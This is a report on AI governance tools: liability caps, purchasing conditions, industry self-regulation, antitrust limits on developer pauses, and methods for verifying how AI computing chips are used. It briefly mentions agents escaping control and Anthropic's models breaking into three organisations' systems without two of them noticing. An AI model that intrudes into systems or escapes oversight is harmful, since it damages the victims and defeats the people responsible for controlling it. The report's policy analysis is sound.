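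The insurers inspect each plant and charge higher premiums where they find weaknesses. Trout reports that their ratings correlate with the findings of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The second layer also gives every operator a financial reason to care about safety at other companies' plants. No operator has needed that layer so far. The accident at Three Mile Island in 1979 cost the insurers about $71 million.

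### Whether the cap weakens care

Critics call the cap a subsidy because operators avoid paying the full cost of the worst accidents. The subsidy's value depends on how likely those accidents are. Suppose an accident cost $200 billion, roughly what Japan's government has estimated for Fukushima, and the cap spared the industry about $184 billion of that. The subsidy would be worth $1.84 million per reactor per year if each reactor's annual chance of such an accident were one in 100,000, and $184,000 if it were one in a million.

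Published estimates vary just as widely. In 1990 the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell put the figure at about $22 million per reactor per year. Anthony Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes reworked the calculation in 1998 and got $2.3 million, and in 2008 the Congressional Budget Office estimated about $600,000.

A subsidy of this kind makes operators less careful only if they would have done more to avoid paying the extra damages. That seems doubtful for nuclear plants. The owner of a wrecked reactor loses the plant and has to pay for the cleanup, which cost about $1 billion at Three Mile Island. A regulator can also close a plant whose operator takes too many risks.

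The cap would be more dangerous for AI, because a developer whose model helps cause a disaster loses no comparable asset. Its computers and model may still work. Weil rejects Price–Anderson as a template for AI for a different reason. He argues that regulation can make up for the limited liability of nuclear operators because engineers know how to make a reactor safe, but nobody knows how to make an arbitrarily capable AI system safe. He therefore wants developers to bear the risk of a catastrophe themselves or through private insurance. Trout would accept a cap if it were high enough, arguing that the threat of still larger damages would do little to make developers more careful.

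Pooling would raise less money in AI. If six frontier developers each owed $2 billion after an accident at any of them, the pool would hold $12 billion, which would cover a small part of the damage from the disasters that worry Weil.

### Liability or regulation

Developers usually know more about their models than officials do. Liability uses that knowledge without the state having to acquire it, because the developer looks for the cheapest way to avoid paying damages. But a developer can know its own model well and still misjudge the danger, especially if its leaders are as overconfident as Trout suspects. A regulator can overrule its leaders before an accident. It can also compare companies and warn one about a failure at another.

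Courts can take many years to settle damages. After the Exxon Valdez spilled oil off Alaska in 1989, a jury awarded $5 billion in punitive damages in 1994, and the Supreme Court settled the amount at about $500 million in 2008. Weil argues that a clear statute could still change developers' conduct long before anyone wins a case, because developers respond to the damages they expect. This is plausible, but the law was not clear in 2026. Developers could not tell which standard a court would apply to an escaped agent, or whether punitive damages would follow.

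Some companies may already be adjusting to the threat of lawsuits. Cohen and colleagues advise them to record every decision to relax a safeguard, the risks they considered, and who approved it, because such records can rebut a charge of recklessness. The advice could make managers think harder before testing an agent, or it could improve the records without changing the decisions.

Causation is hardest to prove for the worst disasters. If terrorists used a model to help make a biological weapon, victims who sued the developer would have to show which model the terrorists used and that the attack would have failed without it. A company that runs the model on its own servers may have records of the conversations, but there might be none if the terrorists had downloaded an open-weight model. A regulator can require safeguards in advance without having to prove that a particular developer's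 model caused a death.

Cyberattacks leave better evidence, but somebody has to look for it. Two of the three organisations that Anthropic's models entered had not noticed the intrusion, according to Cohen and colleagues. They could not have sued until Anthropic searched its records and told them. A rule requiring developers to search their records and tell victims would therefore also strengthen liability. SB 53's requirement to publish a safety framework would too, because a claimant can cite a broken promise as evidence that the developer was careless.

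## Government contracts, customers and industry bodies

A buyer can make it profitable for AI developers to follow a safety rule by purchasing only from those that meet its standard. An industry body can do the same if it controls something companies need, such as the ability to accept payment cards. Fines, licences and lawsuits work differently, by making it costly to break a rule.

### How the US government buys cloud services

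The US government has attached security conditions to cloud computing since 2011, through the Federal Risk and Authorization Management Program (FedRAMP). A company that wants to hold federal data on its servers normally needs an authorisation. The traditional procedure has five steps:

1. The company works out how much harm a breach could do, which places its service at a low, moderate or high impact level.
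2. It adopts the security measures for that level (more than 300 at the moderate level) and describes them in a security plan.
3. An accredited outside assessor, which the company usually hires, tests the measures.
4. A federal agency reviews the results and decides whether to authorise the service.
5. The company keeps scanning for weaknesses and has a fresh assessment every year. The government can suspend or revoke the authorisation.

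Other agencies can reuse the first agency's review, so a single authorisation helps a company sell to the whole federal government. This makes authorisation worth far more than one contract, but the incentive to seek it weakens if agencies buy from unauthorised companies anyway. Mitch and colleagues found that FedRAMP had struggled to keep up with applications, and that some agencies had used uncertified services because of the delays.

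Their study for RAND proposes a version for AI developers. A developer would have to build security into its systems from the start, with stricter requirements where the government's data was more sensitive or a failure would do more damage. It would submit a security plan, pass an outside audit, report incidents and renew its authorisation periodically. The White House budget office could create the scheme through policy guidance and federal purchasing rules, but compulsory standards for all developers would need an act of Congress. The scheme covers security, such as protecting a model's weights from thieves, and would not test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon.

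### When a developer can decline the business

A purchasing condition binds only companies that want the contract. Suppose authorisation would cost $100 million a year. A developer making $150 million a year in profit from federal work would comply, but one making $60 million would give up the work and change nothing. The government also can't tighten the requirements much, because the first developer would leave too once the cost passed $150 million. Mitch and colleagues therefore rate both the security this approach would achieve and the likelihood of compliance as medium.

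A developer can also keep the contract while limiting the changes it makes to comply. Cloud companies already run separate, better-protected services for government customers. An AI developer could do the same, keeping federal data safe while running its research models on a less secure network. To protect the public, the government would have to apply its conditions to the whole company instead of only the product it buys.

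Government contracts can put pressure on developers even without a written condition. A 2026 executive order from President Trump gives the government up to 30 days' access to advanced models before release. Participation is officially voluntary, but TechTarget notes that companies with federal contracts may have to take part in practice. Unwritten requirements are quick to introduce, but developers can't easily challenge them and the public can't tell whether officials apply them evenly.

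### California's purchasing order

The State of California's *Executive Order N-5-26*, which Governor Newsom signed on 30 March 2026, calls public purchasing one of the most powerful tools governments have to shape markets. It gave two state departments 120 days to recommend new certifications for companies that sell to the state. Vendors would "attest to and explain" their safeguards against three kinds of misuse in particular:

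- illegal content, such as child sexual abuse material and intimate images shared without consent
- models that display harmful bias
- violations of civil rights and liberties, including free speech, voting and protection from unlawful surveillance

The order does not mention biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control, though the departments could add other subjects. It also relies on the vendor's own account and does not require an outside check. A vendor that lied to win a contract might still face a suit under California's False Claims Act, which allows triple damages.

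The order also told officials to recommend ways to bar companies that a court had found unlawfully undermined privacy or civil liberties. Another provision has the state review new federal decisions to label a company a supply-chain risk. Newsday traces this provision to the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic over limits on military use.

Lawyers and commentators disagreed about how much California's executive order on AI procurement would achieve. Bloomberg Government's *California AI Order’s Procurement Play Is a Regulation Shake-up* credited it with giving AI rules real force. Ropes & Gray's *Newsom Signs Executive Order Establishing AI Vendor Certification and Procurement Framework* (2026) called it "legally modest in its ambition", because it only required departments to recommend certifications that the state might adopt. Akin Gump's *Executive Order N-5-26* (2026) added that the order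 lacks the force of law and does not direct agencies to re-examine existing contracts.

Later events support the more cautious reading. The recommendations were due on 28 July. On 8 July the state announced an agreement that lets state departments, cities and counties buy Anthropic's assistant, Claude, at half price. The California Department of Technology's *California expands AI access across state government through Anthropic partnership* (2026) says the state used its purchasing power to get new tools "fast and for the best price", but does not mention the certifications. Newsom's September order on AI safety cites the purchasing order but reports no new certification either.

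The agreement also shows how buying from a developer can complicate regulating it. California's Office of Emergency Services uses Claude to find and fix weaknesses in state software. The same office receives Anthropic's incident reports under SB 53, and under AB 1 it could order Anthropic to suspend a model. Officials may hesitate to suspend a product that protects their own computers.

By November, the governor's advisers were recommending compulsory rules. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026) sets out a plan for the state to write baseline standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. These standards would bind even developers that sell nothing to the state, unlike purchasing conditions.

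### Who pays for safety in a market

Private customers may want safer AI models too. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) presents a mathematical model of one AI provider and several competing businesses that use its product, such as travel agencies whose chatbots might give customers bad legal advice about cancellations. Such accidents damage the agencies' reputations or lead to penalties. They don't harm the provider directly, but it can charge more for a safer AI model.

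The game has four stages. The provider first decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each customer. Each customer then decides how much safety training to add, and finally the customers compete for sales. The provider and the customers both do their safety spending on data for safety training. Each extra piece of data helps less than the last, and the provider's general data helps less than a customer's own.

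With simple values for two of Tsoy's parameters, a customer's level of safety is

*s* = *k* + √*n*

where *k* is the customer's own data and *n* is the provider's. Accidents cost the customer *Ab*/*s*, where *b* measures how expensive they are and *A* measures how strongly higher costs reduce its profit. If each piece of data costs λ, the customer keeps adding data until one more piece saves exactly what it costs, which happens when

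*s* = √(*Ab*/λ)

Suppose this target is 100. If the provider uses 2,500 pieces of data, it contributes 50 and the customer adds the other 50. If the provider uses 10,000, it contributes 100 and the customer adds nothing. Up to 10,000 pieces, more spending by the provider saves its customers money but doesn't make the chatbots safer.

Competition gives customers an extra reason to spend on safety, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals. Those sales are a gain for the agency, but for the industry as a whole they are partly a transfer between companies. Under Tsoy's formulas, with five customers and moderately similar products, each customer's incentive to reduce accidents is about 2.3 times what it would be if the five maximised their joint profit. In the simple version above, each would aim for about 1.5 times as much safety.

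The provider gains more from a safety improvement when it has more customers, because one improvement benefits them all. Suppose an improvement costs $6 million and saves each of ten customers $1 million. If the provider can negotiate fees worth only half of each saving, it would receive $5 million and not make the improvement, even though its customers would save $10 million in total. With 14 customers, it would receive $7 million and make the improvement.

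If the provider charges for each unit of text its model processes, it invests less when the same number of customers compete more fiercely because their products have become more alike. The fee raises a customer's costs, and the customer loses more sales as a result when rivals sell similar products, so the provider can collect less of the benefit of its investment. A flat subscription avoids this problem and leads the provider to invest more.

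Tsoy then compares what a regulator could do:

| Measure | Effect on safety | Effect on profits |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum standard, enforced by audits | Rises only if the standard exceeds what the market would have reached | A moderate standard can raise the industry's profits; a strict one can drive the provider or its customers away |
| Higher fines for accidents | Rises, because accidents cost customers more | Fall |
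| Subsidies for safety work | Rises, if the money goes to whoever would otherwise pay for the next improvement | Rise, at the government's expense |

The first row matters for audits of AI providers. If the provider in the example above had been using fewer than 2,500 pieces of data, a rule requiring it to use 2,500 would leave the chatbots exactly as safe as before, because the customers would cut back. The rule would still avoid some duplicated work. Splitting existing liability differently would not make the chatbots safer either, since the provider would pass its share on through higher fees.

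These results depend on strong assumptions. Tsoy assumes perfect enforcement, meaning that audits catch every breach and fines are large enough to deter it. American fines of $1 million are too small for that. Subsidies need checking too, because a developer could otherwise take the money and label ordinary product work as safety training. The calculations also rely on there being similar customers, one main provider, and a technology that does not drive any customer out of business.

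The most important assumption for frontier AI is that customers bear the losses from accidents. Tsoy excludes catastrophes and considers smaller errors, such as toxic language. Customers lose little when a model harms strangers, so *b* would be close to zero for a biological attack, and they would pay almost nothing to prevent one. Competition among customers may therefore make chatbots more polite and accurate but do little to reduce the risks that SB 53 addresses.

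### How card networks police merchants

An industry can sometimes penalize carelessness that would otherwise go unpunished. Thieves who steal card details from one shop can use them elsewhere, so a careless shop causes losses for banks and damages trust in every card. In 2004 the major card networks, including Visa and Mastercard, agreed on a common security standard that covers areas such as encryption, access to card data and regular testing.

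The card networks enforce the standard through contracts. A merchant needs a bank to process its card payments, and the bank needs the network. If a merchant ignores the standard, the network can charge the bank, which recovers the money from the merchant. The bank can also stop processing the merchant's payments, which would ruin most shops.

In late 2006 Visa announced monthly fines for banks whose large merchants had not shown that they complied with the card data security standard, and $20 million in rewards for banks whose merchants had. By the end of 2007 more than three quarters of its largest American merchants had shown that they complied, up from about one in eight roughly two years earlier. The standard had existed throughout that period, so the fines and rewards probably caused much of the increase, although several well-publicised thefts of card data also worried merchants.

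Cloud companies could play a similar role in AI. Most developers rent at least some of their computing power, and a supplier could refuse to serve a developer that failed an outside audit. But the largest suppliers have conflicting interests. Google and Microsoft build their own models, and Amazon and Google have invested in Anthropic, whereas a card network does not own the shops it disciplines. The cloud companies would also lose income from any developer they cut off.

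### How nuclear operators inspect one another

American nuclear operators founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO) in 1979, months after the accident at Three Mile Island. About every two years, INPO sends each plant a team that includes experienced staff from other operators. The team watches people at work for about two weeks and grades the plant from one (best) to five. INPO keeps the grades from the public but shares them at a meeting of the industry's chief executives. A poor grade embarrasses an executive in front of the people best able to judge it, and can raise the plant's insurance premiums.

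*Hostages of Each Other* (1994), a study of INPO by the political scientist Joseph Rees, explains why the operators accepted this. After Three Mile Island, they believed another accident anywhere could close every plant in the country. Most were also regional monopolies, so they could share their methods without helping a competitor.

Peer pressure alone was not always enough. INPO criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant for years with little effect. Its criticism helped to force out the owner's top executives only after the Nuclear Regulatory Commission closed the plant in 1987. Unplanned reactor shutdowns became much rarer across the industry after 1980, but the commission was also tightening its supervision in those years, so nobody can say how much of the improvement INPO caused.

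American chemical companies tried self-regulation without comparable sanctions. After a gas leak at Bhopal in India killed thousands of people in 1984, their trade association created the Responsible Care programme, which committed members to codes of safe conduct. *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (King and Lenox, 2000) compared members' toxic emissions with those of other chemical companies and found that members improved no faster, and possibly more slowly. A company could join for the reputation and change little, because there were no outside checks and no real threat of expulsion.

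The Frontier Model Forum is the closest AI equivalent to the nuclear industry's safety body, but it does not grade its members' safety or control anything they need to stay in business. AI developers also compete directly for customers and staff, so a visiting inspector from a rival could learn valuable secrets. An accident at one developer could also send its customers to another, whereas a nuclear operator had little to gain from a competitor's disaster.

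Mitch and colleagues propose an industry consortium in which outside auditors would inspect developers, a committee would review the results, and a public register would list the developers that passed. The consortium could withdraw a developer's certificate and publish the reason. The proposal's main weakness is that a developer that stayed out would lose only reputation. Certificates would matter more if governments, cloud companies or insurers refused to deal with developers that lacked one.

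Industry standards may also be too lenient. A federal review found that the electricity industry's cybersecurity standards did not fully cover recognised good practice. Government standards can become outdated. Another review found that the Department of Homeland Security had not updated its cybersecurity guidance for chemical plants in more than ten years. For AI, a public body could set minimum requirements and let the industry update the technical details.

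### Whether developers may agree to slow down

Frontier developers that want more time for testing could agree to wait together, but American antitrust law makes such an agreement risky. The Sherman Act of 1890 forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade, and private parties who win a suit under it can collect triple damages.

On 18 September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division, the Associated Press reported. They allege that the companies' leaders formed an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower AI development. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had asked the US government for a narrow antitrust waiver so that developers could discuss safety. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had said that safety work did not need to wait for a waiver.

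The subscribers have a difficult case if they can point only to public statements. The Supreme Court ruled in 2007 that a complaint must contain facts suggesting an agreement, because companies often act alike without one. Companies can also legally lobby together for a law, even one that would reduce competition.

Whether developers need a waiver depends on what they want to do. Altman's view is sound for much ordinary safety work. Antitrust agencies said in 2014 that companies could generally share information about cyber threats. Developers could exchange test methods or warnings about escaped agents on similar terms, as long as they left out prices and release plans.

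An agreement to delay new models would be much harder to defend, because it directly limits what customers can buy. In 1978 the Supreme Court rejected an engineering society's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings. The court held that an association cannot justify restricting competition by arguing that competition itself is dangerous. AI developers defending an agreement to pause would be making almost the same argument.

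Punishing a developer that broke the agreement would add another risk. In 1941 the court ruled against clothing makers who had jointly refused to supply shops that sold copied designs. The makers ran their own system of inspections and fines, and the court objected that they were acting as a private government. A developers' body that cut off a reckless member could face the same objection.

Competition authorities have good reason to be wary of a broad waiver. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW €875 million for colluding with Daimler over systems that clean diesel exhaust. The carmakers held legitimate technical meetings, but also used them to agree not to clean exhaust better than the law required. AI developers with a broad waiver could similarly agree on a weak safety test and call it an industry standard.

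In November 2026 the US Chamber of Commerce, a business group, published antitrust experts' answers to a question about such an exemption. Most opposed one but welcomed guidance from regulators. Guidance would reassure companies about the government's intentions, but it would not stop private parties like the subscribers from suing. A statute would be safer for an enforceable pause, because if the law required each developer to wait, as California's proposed caps on research computing might, the developers would not need an agreement with one another.

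### Tax relief and lighter supervision

Governments could also reward safety through the tax system. A 20% tax credit would reduce the cost of a $100 million safety programme to $80 million. However, a developer that makes a loss owes little or no tax on profits, so it would gain little or nothing immediately unless the government paid the credit in cash.

Tax credits also reward whatever a company can label as safety work. China once offered large tax cuts to companies whose research spending passed a set share of their sales. *Notching R&D Investment with Corporate Income Tax Cuts in China* (Chen, Liu, Suárez Serrato and Xu, 2021) estimated that about a quarter of the research spending these companies reported was other expenses relabeled as research. The problem could be worse in AI, because work that makes a model follow instructions more reliably can improve both safety and sales.

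A regulator could instead inspect developers with good records less often. Suppose a developer saves $10 million by skipping a test, has a 20% chance of being caught and would pay a $1 million fine. The expected fine is only $200,000. If getting caught also meant losing lighter supervision worth $60 million, the expected loss would rise to $12.2 million, more than the developer saves by skipping the test. The threat of losing such a reward works like a larger fine, which is useful where legislators have kept fines low.

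A regulator may stop inspecting companies that have learned to appear safe. The American workplace safety agency runs a scheme that exempts sites with good safety programmes from routine inspections. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that the agency's checks were too weak to ensure that only qualified sites took part, and that some sites had stayed in the scheme after fatal accidents.

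Certificates carry the same danger. The retailer Target was certified under the payment card standard in September 2013, and about two months later hackers began stealing the details of 40 million cards from its systems. A regulator that supervises trusted developers more lightly can reduce this risk by still inspecting some of them at random and without warning, and by ending the lighter supervision for any that hide an incident.

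## Verifying how computing power is used

Verification means using evidence, rather than trust, to establish that a party is following a rule. Rival governments that agree to limit AI training need it most, because neither will comply if it suspects the other of secretly breaking the agreement. A state could use some of the same methods on companies at home. For example, California's proposed caps on research computing would work only if officials could distinguish computing used for research from computing used to serve customers.

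Most proposals start with compute, the processing work that goes into training or running a model, and with the chips that do this work.

### Why verifiers look at chips

Training a leading model takes thousands of specialised chips running for months, and chips are hard to hide in such numbers. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) reports that a site with 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips draws about 130 megawatts. Model weights and algorithms, by contrast, fit on a few storage drives, and anyone with access can copy them without outsiders noticing. Electricity is easy to measure but has too many other uses to be a reliable sign of AI development. For these reasons, *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), concludes that verifiers can account for computing power less intrusively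 than for the other ingredients of AI.

Few companies can make the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) note in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC produces almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory the chips need, and one firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits. With these companies' cooperation, governments could track every new chip from the factory or stop production altogether.

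### How compute accounting works

Compute accounting is an attempt to show that permitted work explains everything a set of chips could have done. It has three steps:

1. **Locate the chips.** Owners declare how many they have and where. Inspectors count a random sample and look for sites that nobody declared.
2. **Establish what the chips are doing.** Operators declare each job, such as training a model or answering customers' questions. The verifier checks that the job happened as described and that the rules allow it.
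3. **Compare the declared work with capacity.** The verifier adds up the confirmed jobs and sees how much computing time remains unexplained.

Suppose an operator has 10,000 chips, which can supply 21.6 million chip-hours over 90 days. The operator declares 12 million for training an approved model and 7 million for serving customers, and the verifier confirms both, leaving 2.6 million unaccounted for. If a chip performs 1.4 × 10¹⁸ useful operations an hour, roughly what an H100 achieves in training, those hours could have supplied about 3.6 × 10²⁴ operations. That would be too few to violate a treaty that banned training runs above 10²⁵ operations. If the limit were 10²⁴, however, the operator would have to show that the chips had been idle or under repair.

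Small percentage errors matter more as operators grow. With a million chips, a 5% error over the same 90 days amounts to 108 million chip-hours, or about 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations, which exceeds the size of training run at which SB 53 begins to apply. Some of the error comes from ordinary practice. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips often repeat calculations during training to save memory, so a run that an operator honestly declares at 10²⁵ operations may have taken 1.5 × 10²⁵.

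Baker and colleagues divide verification into four claims to confirm: the declared work took place as described, it complied with the rules, the known sites did no other large-scale work, and there are no hidden sites. A violator will choose the breach least likely to be discovered, so a system that catches 90% of false declarations but only 30% of hidden sites has a detection probability close to 30%.

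### Six layers of evidence

The RAND paper's main proposal is to collect evidence in six largely independent ways, called layers. A fully developed layer could support all four claims by itself, so any additional layers are backups.

| Layer | What it measures | What it would reveal | Readiness | Intrusiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chips | Signed records of the code and data each chip ran | Work that differs from the declaration | Some features exist, but a capable state could probably defeat them | Reaches code and data, which encryption is meant to protect |
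| Network taps | A sample of the data passing between chips | False declarations and undeclared work at known sites | Needs research; the strongest versions need redesigned equipment | Devices handle sensitive traffic |
| Analogue sensors | Power use, temperature and similar signals | Chips working harder than the declared jobs require | Needs research, sensors and secure sites for analysis | Sensors see no code, but the accompanying checks need it |
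| Whistleblower programmes | What staff choose to disclose | Any kind of breach | Could start with little preparation | Limited if staff may report only on agreed subjects |
| Interviews | Staff's answers and the inconsistencies between them | Any kind of breach | Could start with little preparation | May expose secrets unless the questions are narrow |
| National intelligence | Human sources, communications and computer networks | Any kind of breach, including hidden sites | Already in use | Highest, because it does not need consent |

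Security features inside a chip offer the most detailed view of what it did, since other methods rely on inference from outside, but they are also the hardest to trust. Intel reported that 55 vulnerabilities became known in 2024 in its own and its rival AMD's versions of the relevant technology, and engineers often cannot repair a hardware flaw after manufacture. Replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. Engineers can add taps and sensors to existing chips and design these devices primarily for security, but their readings leave a margin of error.

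Chips could also be built to stop working unless the verifier renews a licence. Chips at hidden sites would then soon become useless. However, a government that used such chips would give a rival some power to switch off its computers. One safeguard would be to require several parties to approve any shutdown.

The three layers that depend on people benefit from the large staffs of AI projects. OpenAI listed 287 contributors to GPT-4, and Google listed 1,254 for its first Gemini models. If each of 287 people had an independent 1% chance of exposing a violation, the chance that at least one would do so would be 94%. With 20 people, it would be 18%. Real colleagues influence one another, so these figures are only illustrative, but they show why automation worries Baker and colleagues. As AI systems take over engineering work, fewer people will know enough to report a breach. A small, loyal staff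 would also weaken all three layers at once, so the layers are less independent of one another than they appear.

### How soon the methods could work

Scher and Thiergart surveyed a wider range of methods and estimated how feasible each was and how long it would take to design and put in place.

| Method | Feasibility | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Register of chip owners and locations | High | Under 1 year |
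| Inspectors counting chips | High | Under 1 year |
| Satellite images | High | Under 1 year |
| Interviews and whistleblower programmes | High | Under 1 year |
| Restricting the links between groups of chips | High | 1–2 years |
| Chips that report their location through signal delays | High | 2–4 years |
| Inferring a chip's activity from its power use | Medium | Under 1 year |
| Compute accounting | Medium | Under 1 year |
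| Re-running a sample of declared work | Medium | 1–5 years |
| A data centre that both sides trust | Medium | 1–6 years |
| A secure processor sealed in with each chip | Medium | 2–5 years |

"High" means that Scher and Thiergart knew of no major technical obstacle, and "medium" means that some innovation was necessary but fewer than 200 experts could probably manage it in a year. Their estimates assume a political effort like the American response to the attacks of 11 September 2001. They call their assumptions very optimistic and have low confidence in most of the figures. The ratings describe how easily governments could adopt a method, not how much it would reveal. Satellite images score well, but the survey warns against relying on them to find secret data centres.

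The figure for compute accounting looks especially optimistic. Its strongest form depends on re-running declared work at a trusted site, and the survey estimates that the re-running method and the site will each take at least a year, possibly more than four, to develop. An early version would have to rely on inspectors with extensive access. This fits the survey's broader argument that governments that agree to let inspectors in can do much of the verification before the technology is ready.

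Later research has narrowed the gap but not closed it. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) classified 20 mechanisms and found that most of the readily usable ones support monitoring or administrative enforcement. The mechanisms a treaty would most need, including meters on the chip and proof of how a model was trained, were still in research and development. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes a way to record the data entering and leaving a group of chips without first building a processor that both sides trust. The method would supply raw evidence of what the chips did, but someone would still have to decide whether the rules allowed it.

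### Proving compliance without revealing secrets

Developers least want to share the evidence that best proves compliance. To show exactly how it trained a model, a developer would have to hand over the weights, data and code, which a competitor or foreign government would want. Locations are less sensitive. The United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were, even though this could have helped an attacker.

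One option is to check the training in a small, neutral computing facility guarded by both the operator and the verifier. The operator delivers its training code, its data and copies of the model saved at intervals during training. The verifier supplies the chips and protects them from tampering so that it can trust the results. The operator controls everything that leaves the building, which keeps its secrets inside. The facility then reruns randomly chosen stretches of the training, each from a saved copy, and checks whether the result is close to the next saved copy. It only has to reveal whether the records match.

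The facility needs to repeat only a fraction of the work to catch a large lie. If an operator divides its record into 1,000 stretches and 50 are false, re-running 60 at random has about a 96% chance of hitting at least one of them. If only five are false, the chance falls to 27%. Repeated runs also don't match perfectly, so the verifier must tolerate small differences, and Baker and colleagues want further tests to detect records fabricated to pass the check.

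Security features in chips could do something similar without a special building. Both parties inspect a test program in advance, then the chip runs it on encrypted material and outputs only the result. Britain's AI Security Institute has piloted this with Anthropic and the nonprofit OpenMined for confidential safety evaluations. Against a hostile state, the method would be only as reliable as the chip's security.

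Other methods require less access. An inspector could read an operator's code once while recording how much power the chips draw, then monitor only the power and return if the pattern changes. Or operators could arrange chips in groups of, for example, 128, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones outside. The slow links can carry written answers to customers but not the constant exchange of updates that large training runs need. Inspectors could confirm the arrangement by examining cables and installing cameras, without seeing any code. However, some legitimate services, such as generating video, may need faster links than the rule allows.

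### Finding the chips

All of this assumes that the verifier knows where the chips are. The research group Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, according to Koopmanschap and Barten. It has identified the buildings that house about 15%, though it looked only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that much of the remaining 4.5 million could be traced too, which would leave around a million unaccounted for. A million chips as powerful as the H100 could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations in 90 days, 30 times SB 53's threshold. The missing chips are probably scattered among many small owners, but a treaty's verifiers would have to rule out the possibility that they are concentrated among a few large ones.

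According to a single analysis, satellites can reliably identify data centres above roughly 10 megawatts, enough to power about 10,000 H100 chips. Smaller sites look increasingly like ordinary commercial buildings. Scher and Thiergart therefore recommend tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for buildings. If governments tracked every new chip, they would need to search for hidden ones only once, when the agreement began. Chips made before then would matter less each year, because the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter is growing 2.5-fold a year, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*.

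American export controls are already a test of how well anyone can track chips after selling them. The rules restrict sales of the most advanced AI chips to China, and Nvidia long denied that smugglers were getting its best products into the country. On 3 December 2026 its chief executive, Jensen Huang, told the Senate Banking Committee that "computers are being smuggled with our chips in it". NPR's *What we learned from Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Senate testimony* (2026) calls this his first public acknowledgement that the chips had been smuggled into China. Huang maintained that Nvidia had complied with the controls (Mollman, *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security*, 2026) and blamed a "very complicated" supply chain (The Straits Times, *Nvidia chief Jensen Huang acknowledges chip smuggling in bruising Senate grilling*, 2026).

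Much of the hearing concerned Megaspeed, a Singapore-based customer. Huang said he learned in 2024 that the US government was investigating whether Megaspeed had diverted chips to China. Nvidia later found that Megaspeed did not want it to look into some of the chips at Megaspeed's data centres. Nvidia stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025. Megaspeed denies wrongdoing, and the Senate's inquiry continues. The committee has authorised a subpoena for Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick if he does not appear voluntarily on 17 December, according to *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026).

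The episode shows that a seller can do little by itself. Nvidia could refuse to sell Megaspeed more chips, but that did not affect the chips Megaspeed already had. Under a chip register with a right of inspection, an owner would have to report each resale, and refusing to admit an inspector could itself count as a breach.

Chips that report their own location would help too. A server sends the chip a signal and times the reply, which the chip signs with a secret digital key. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres a second, so a reply that arrives within 10 milliseconds must come from a chip less than 1,000 kilometres away. The check can establish the region but not the building, and it fails if someone extracts the key. It also can't show who is using the chip. Lawmakers worry that Chinese companies rent restricted chips in other countries over the internet, and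 a location check wouldn't detect this because the chips are where they are supposed to be. Detecting it requires cloud companies to identify their customers.

### How thresholds age

How fast a fixed compute threshold becomes outdated depends on how quickly developers learn to train models with less. Researchers call the saving from a new technique its compute efficiency gain, as Epoch AI's *the least understood driver of ai progress* explains. If the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of *r* each year, the time it takes to fall tenfold is

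*t* = 1 / log₁₀ *r* years

If *r* is 3, a capability that once took 10²⁶ operations would take 10²⁵ after about two years and one month. To finish in 90 days, a developer using the chips in the earlier example would need about 3,300 instead of 33,000. Its site would need about 3 megawatts instead of 33, making it too small for satellites to find reliably.

Nobody knows the rate of algorithmic progress well. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) cites an earlier estimate of 2.83-fold a year. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), which combined scores from many tests, estimated about sixfold, or ninefold counting only frontier models. The highest figure comes from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* by MIRI, a research institute that favours halting the development of superintelligence. It looked at the least compute any model had needed to match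 a level others had already reached.

| Source | Yearly fall in training compute for a given capability | Time for 10²⁶ to become 10²⁵ |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier estimate cited in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.83-fold | 2.2 years |
| *International AI Safety Report 2026* | 2- to 6-fold | 1.3 to 3.3 years |
| *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, central estimate | 6-fold (range 1 to 50) | 1.3 years |
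| The same, frontier models only | 9-fold (range 3 to 40) | 1 year |
| MIRI, median | 16-fold | 10 months |
| MIRI, weighted average | 60-fold | 7 months |

MIRI's question is the most relevant to a threshold, which has to keep covering a dangerous capability after the first developer achieves it. But its 60-fold figure depends on weights that the author chose by judgement, and the median of the same data is about a quarter as large. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* attributes most of the gains between 2017 and 2023 to two changes that help more as training runs get bigger, so a developer with a few hundred chips may see much slower progress than these averages imply.

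Falling prices are a poor substitute for these measurements. A model can become cheaper because chips cost less or because suppliers cut their margins, and neither reduces the number of operations needed to train it. *The Price of Progress* (2025) isolates efficiency by taking price trends for open-weight models and dividing out the fall in hardware prices. An online essay, *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, quotes the resulting efficiency gain as about threefold a year and sets it beside two similar estimates. However, this figure describes the cost of running models, not training them, so its agreement with the other estimates is less reassuring than it seems.

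The computing power used in the largest training runs is growing about fivefold a year, according to Epoch AI. At that pace, a developer whose largest run used 2 × 10²⁵ operations would reach 10²⁶ a year later. A fixed threshold therefore covers more developers over time, though a growing number of capable models still fall below it.

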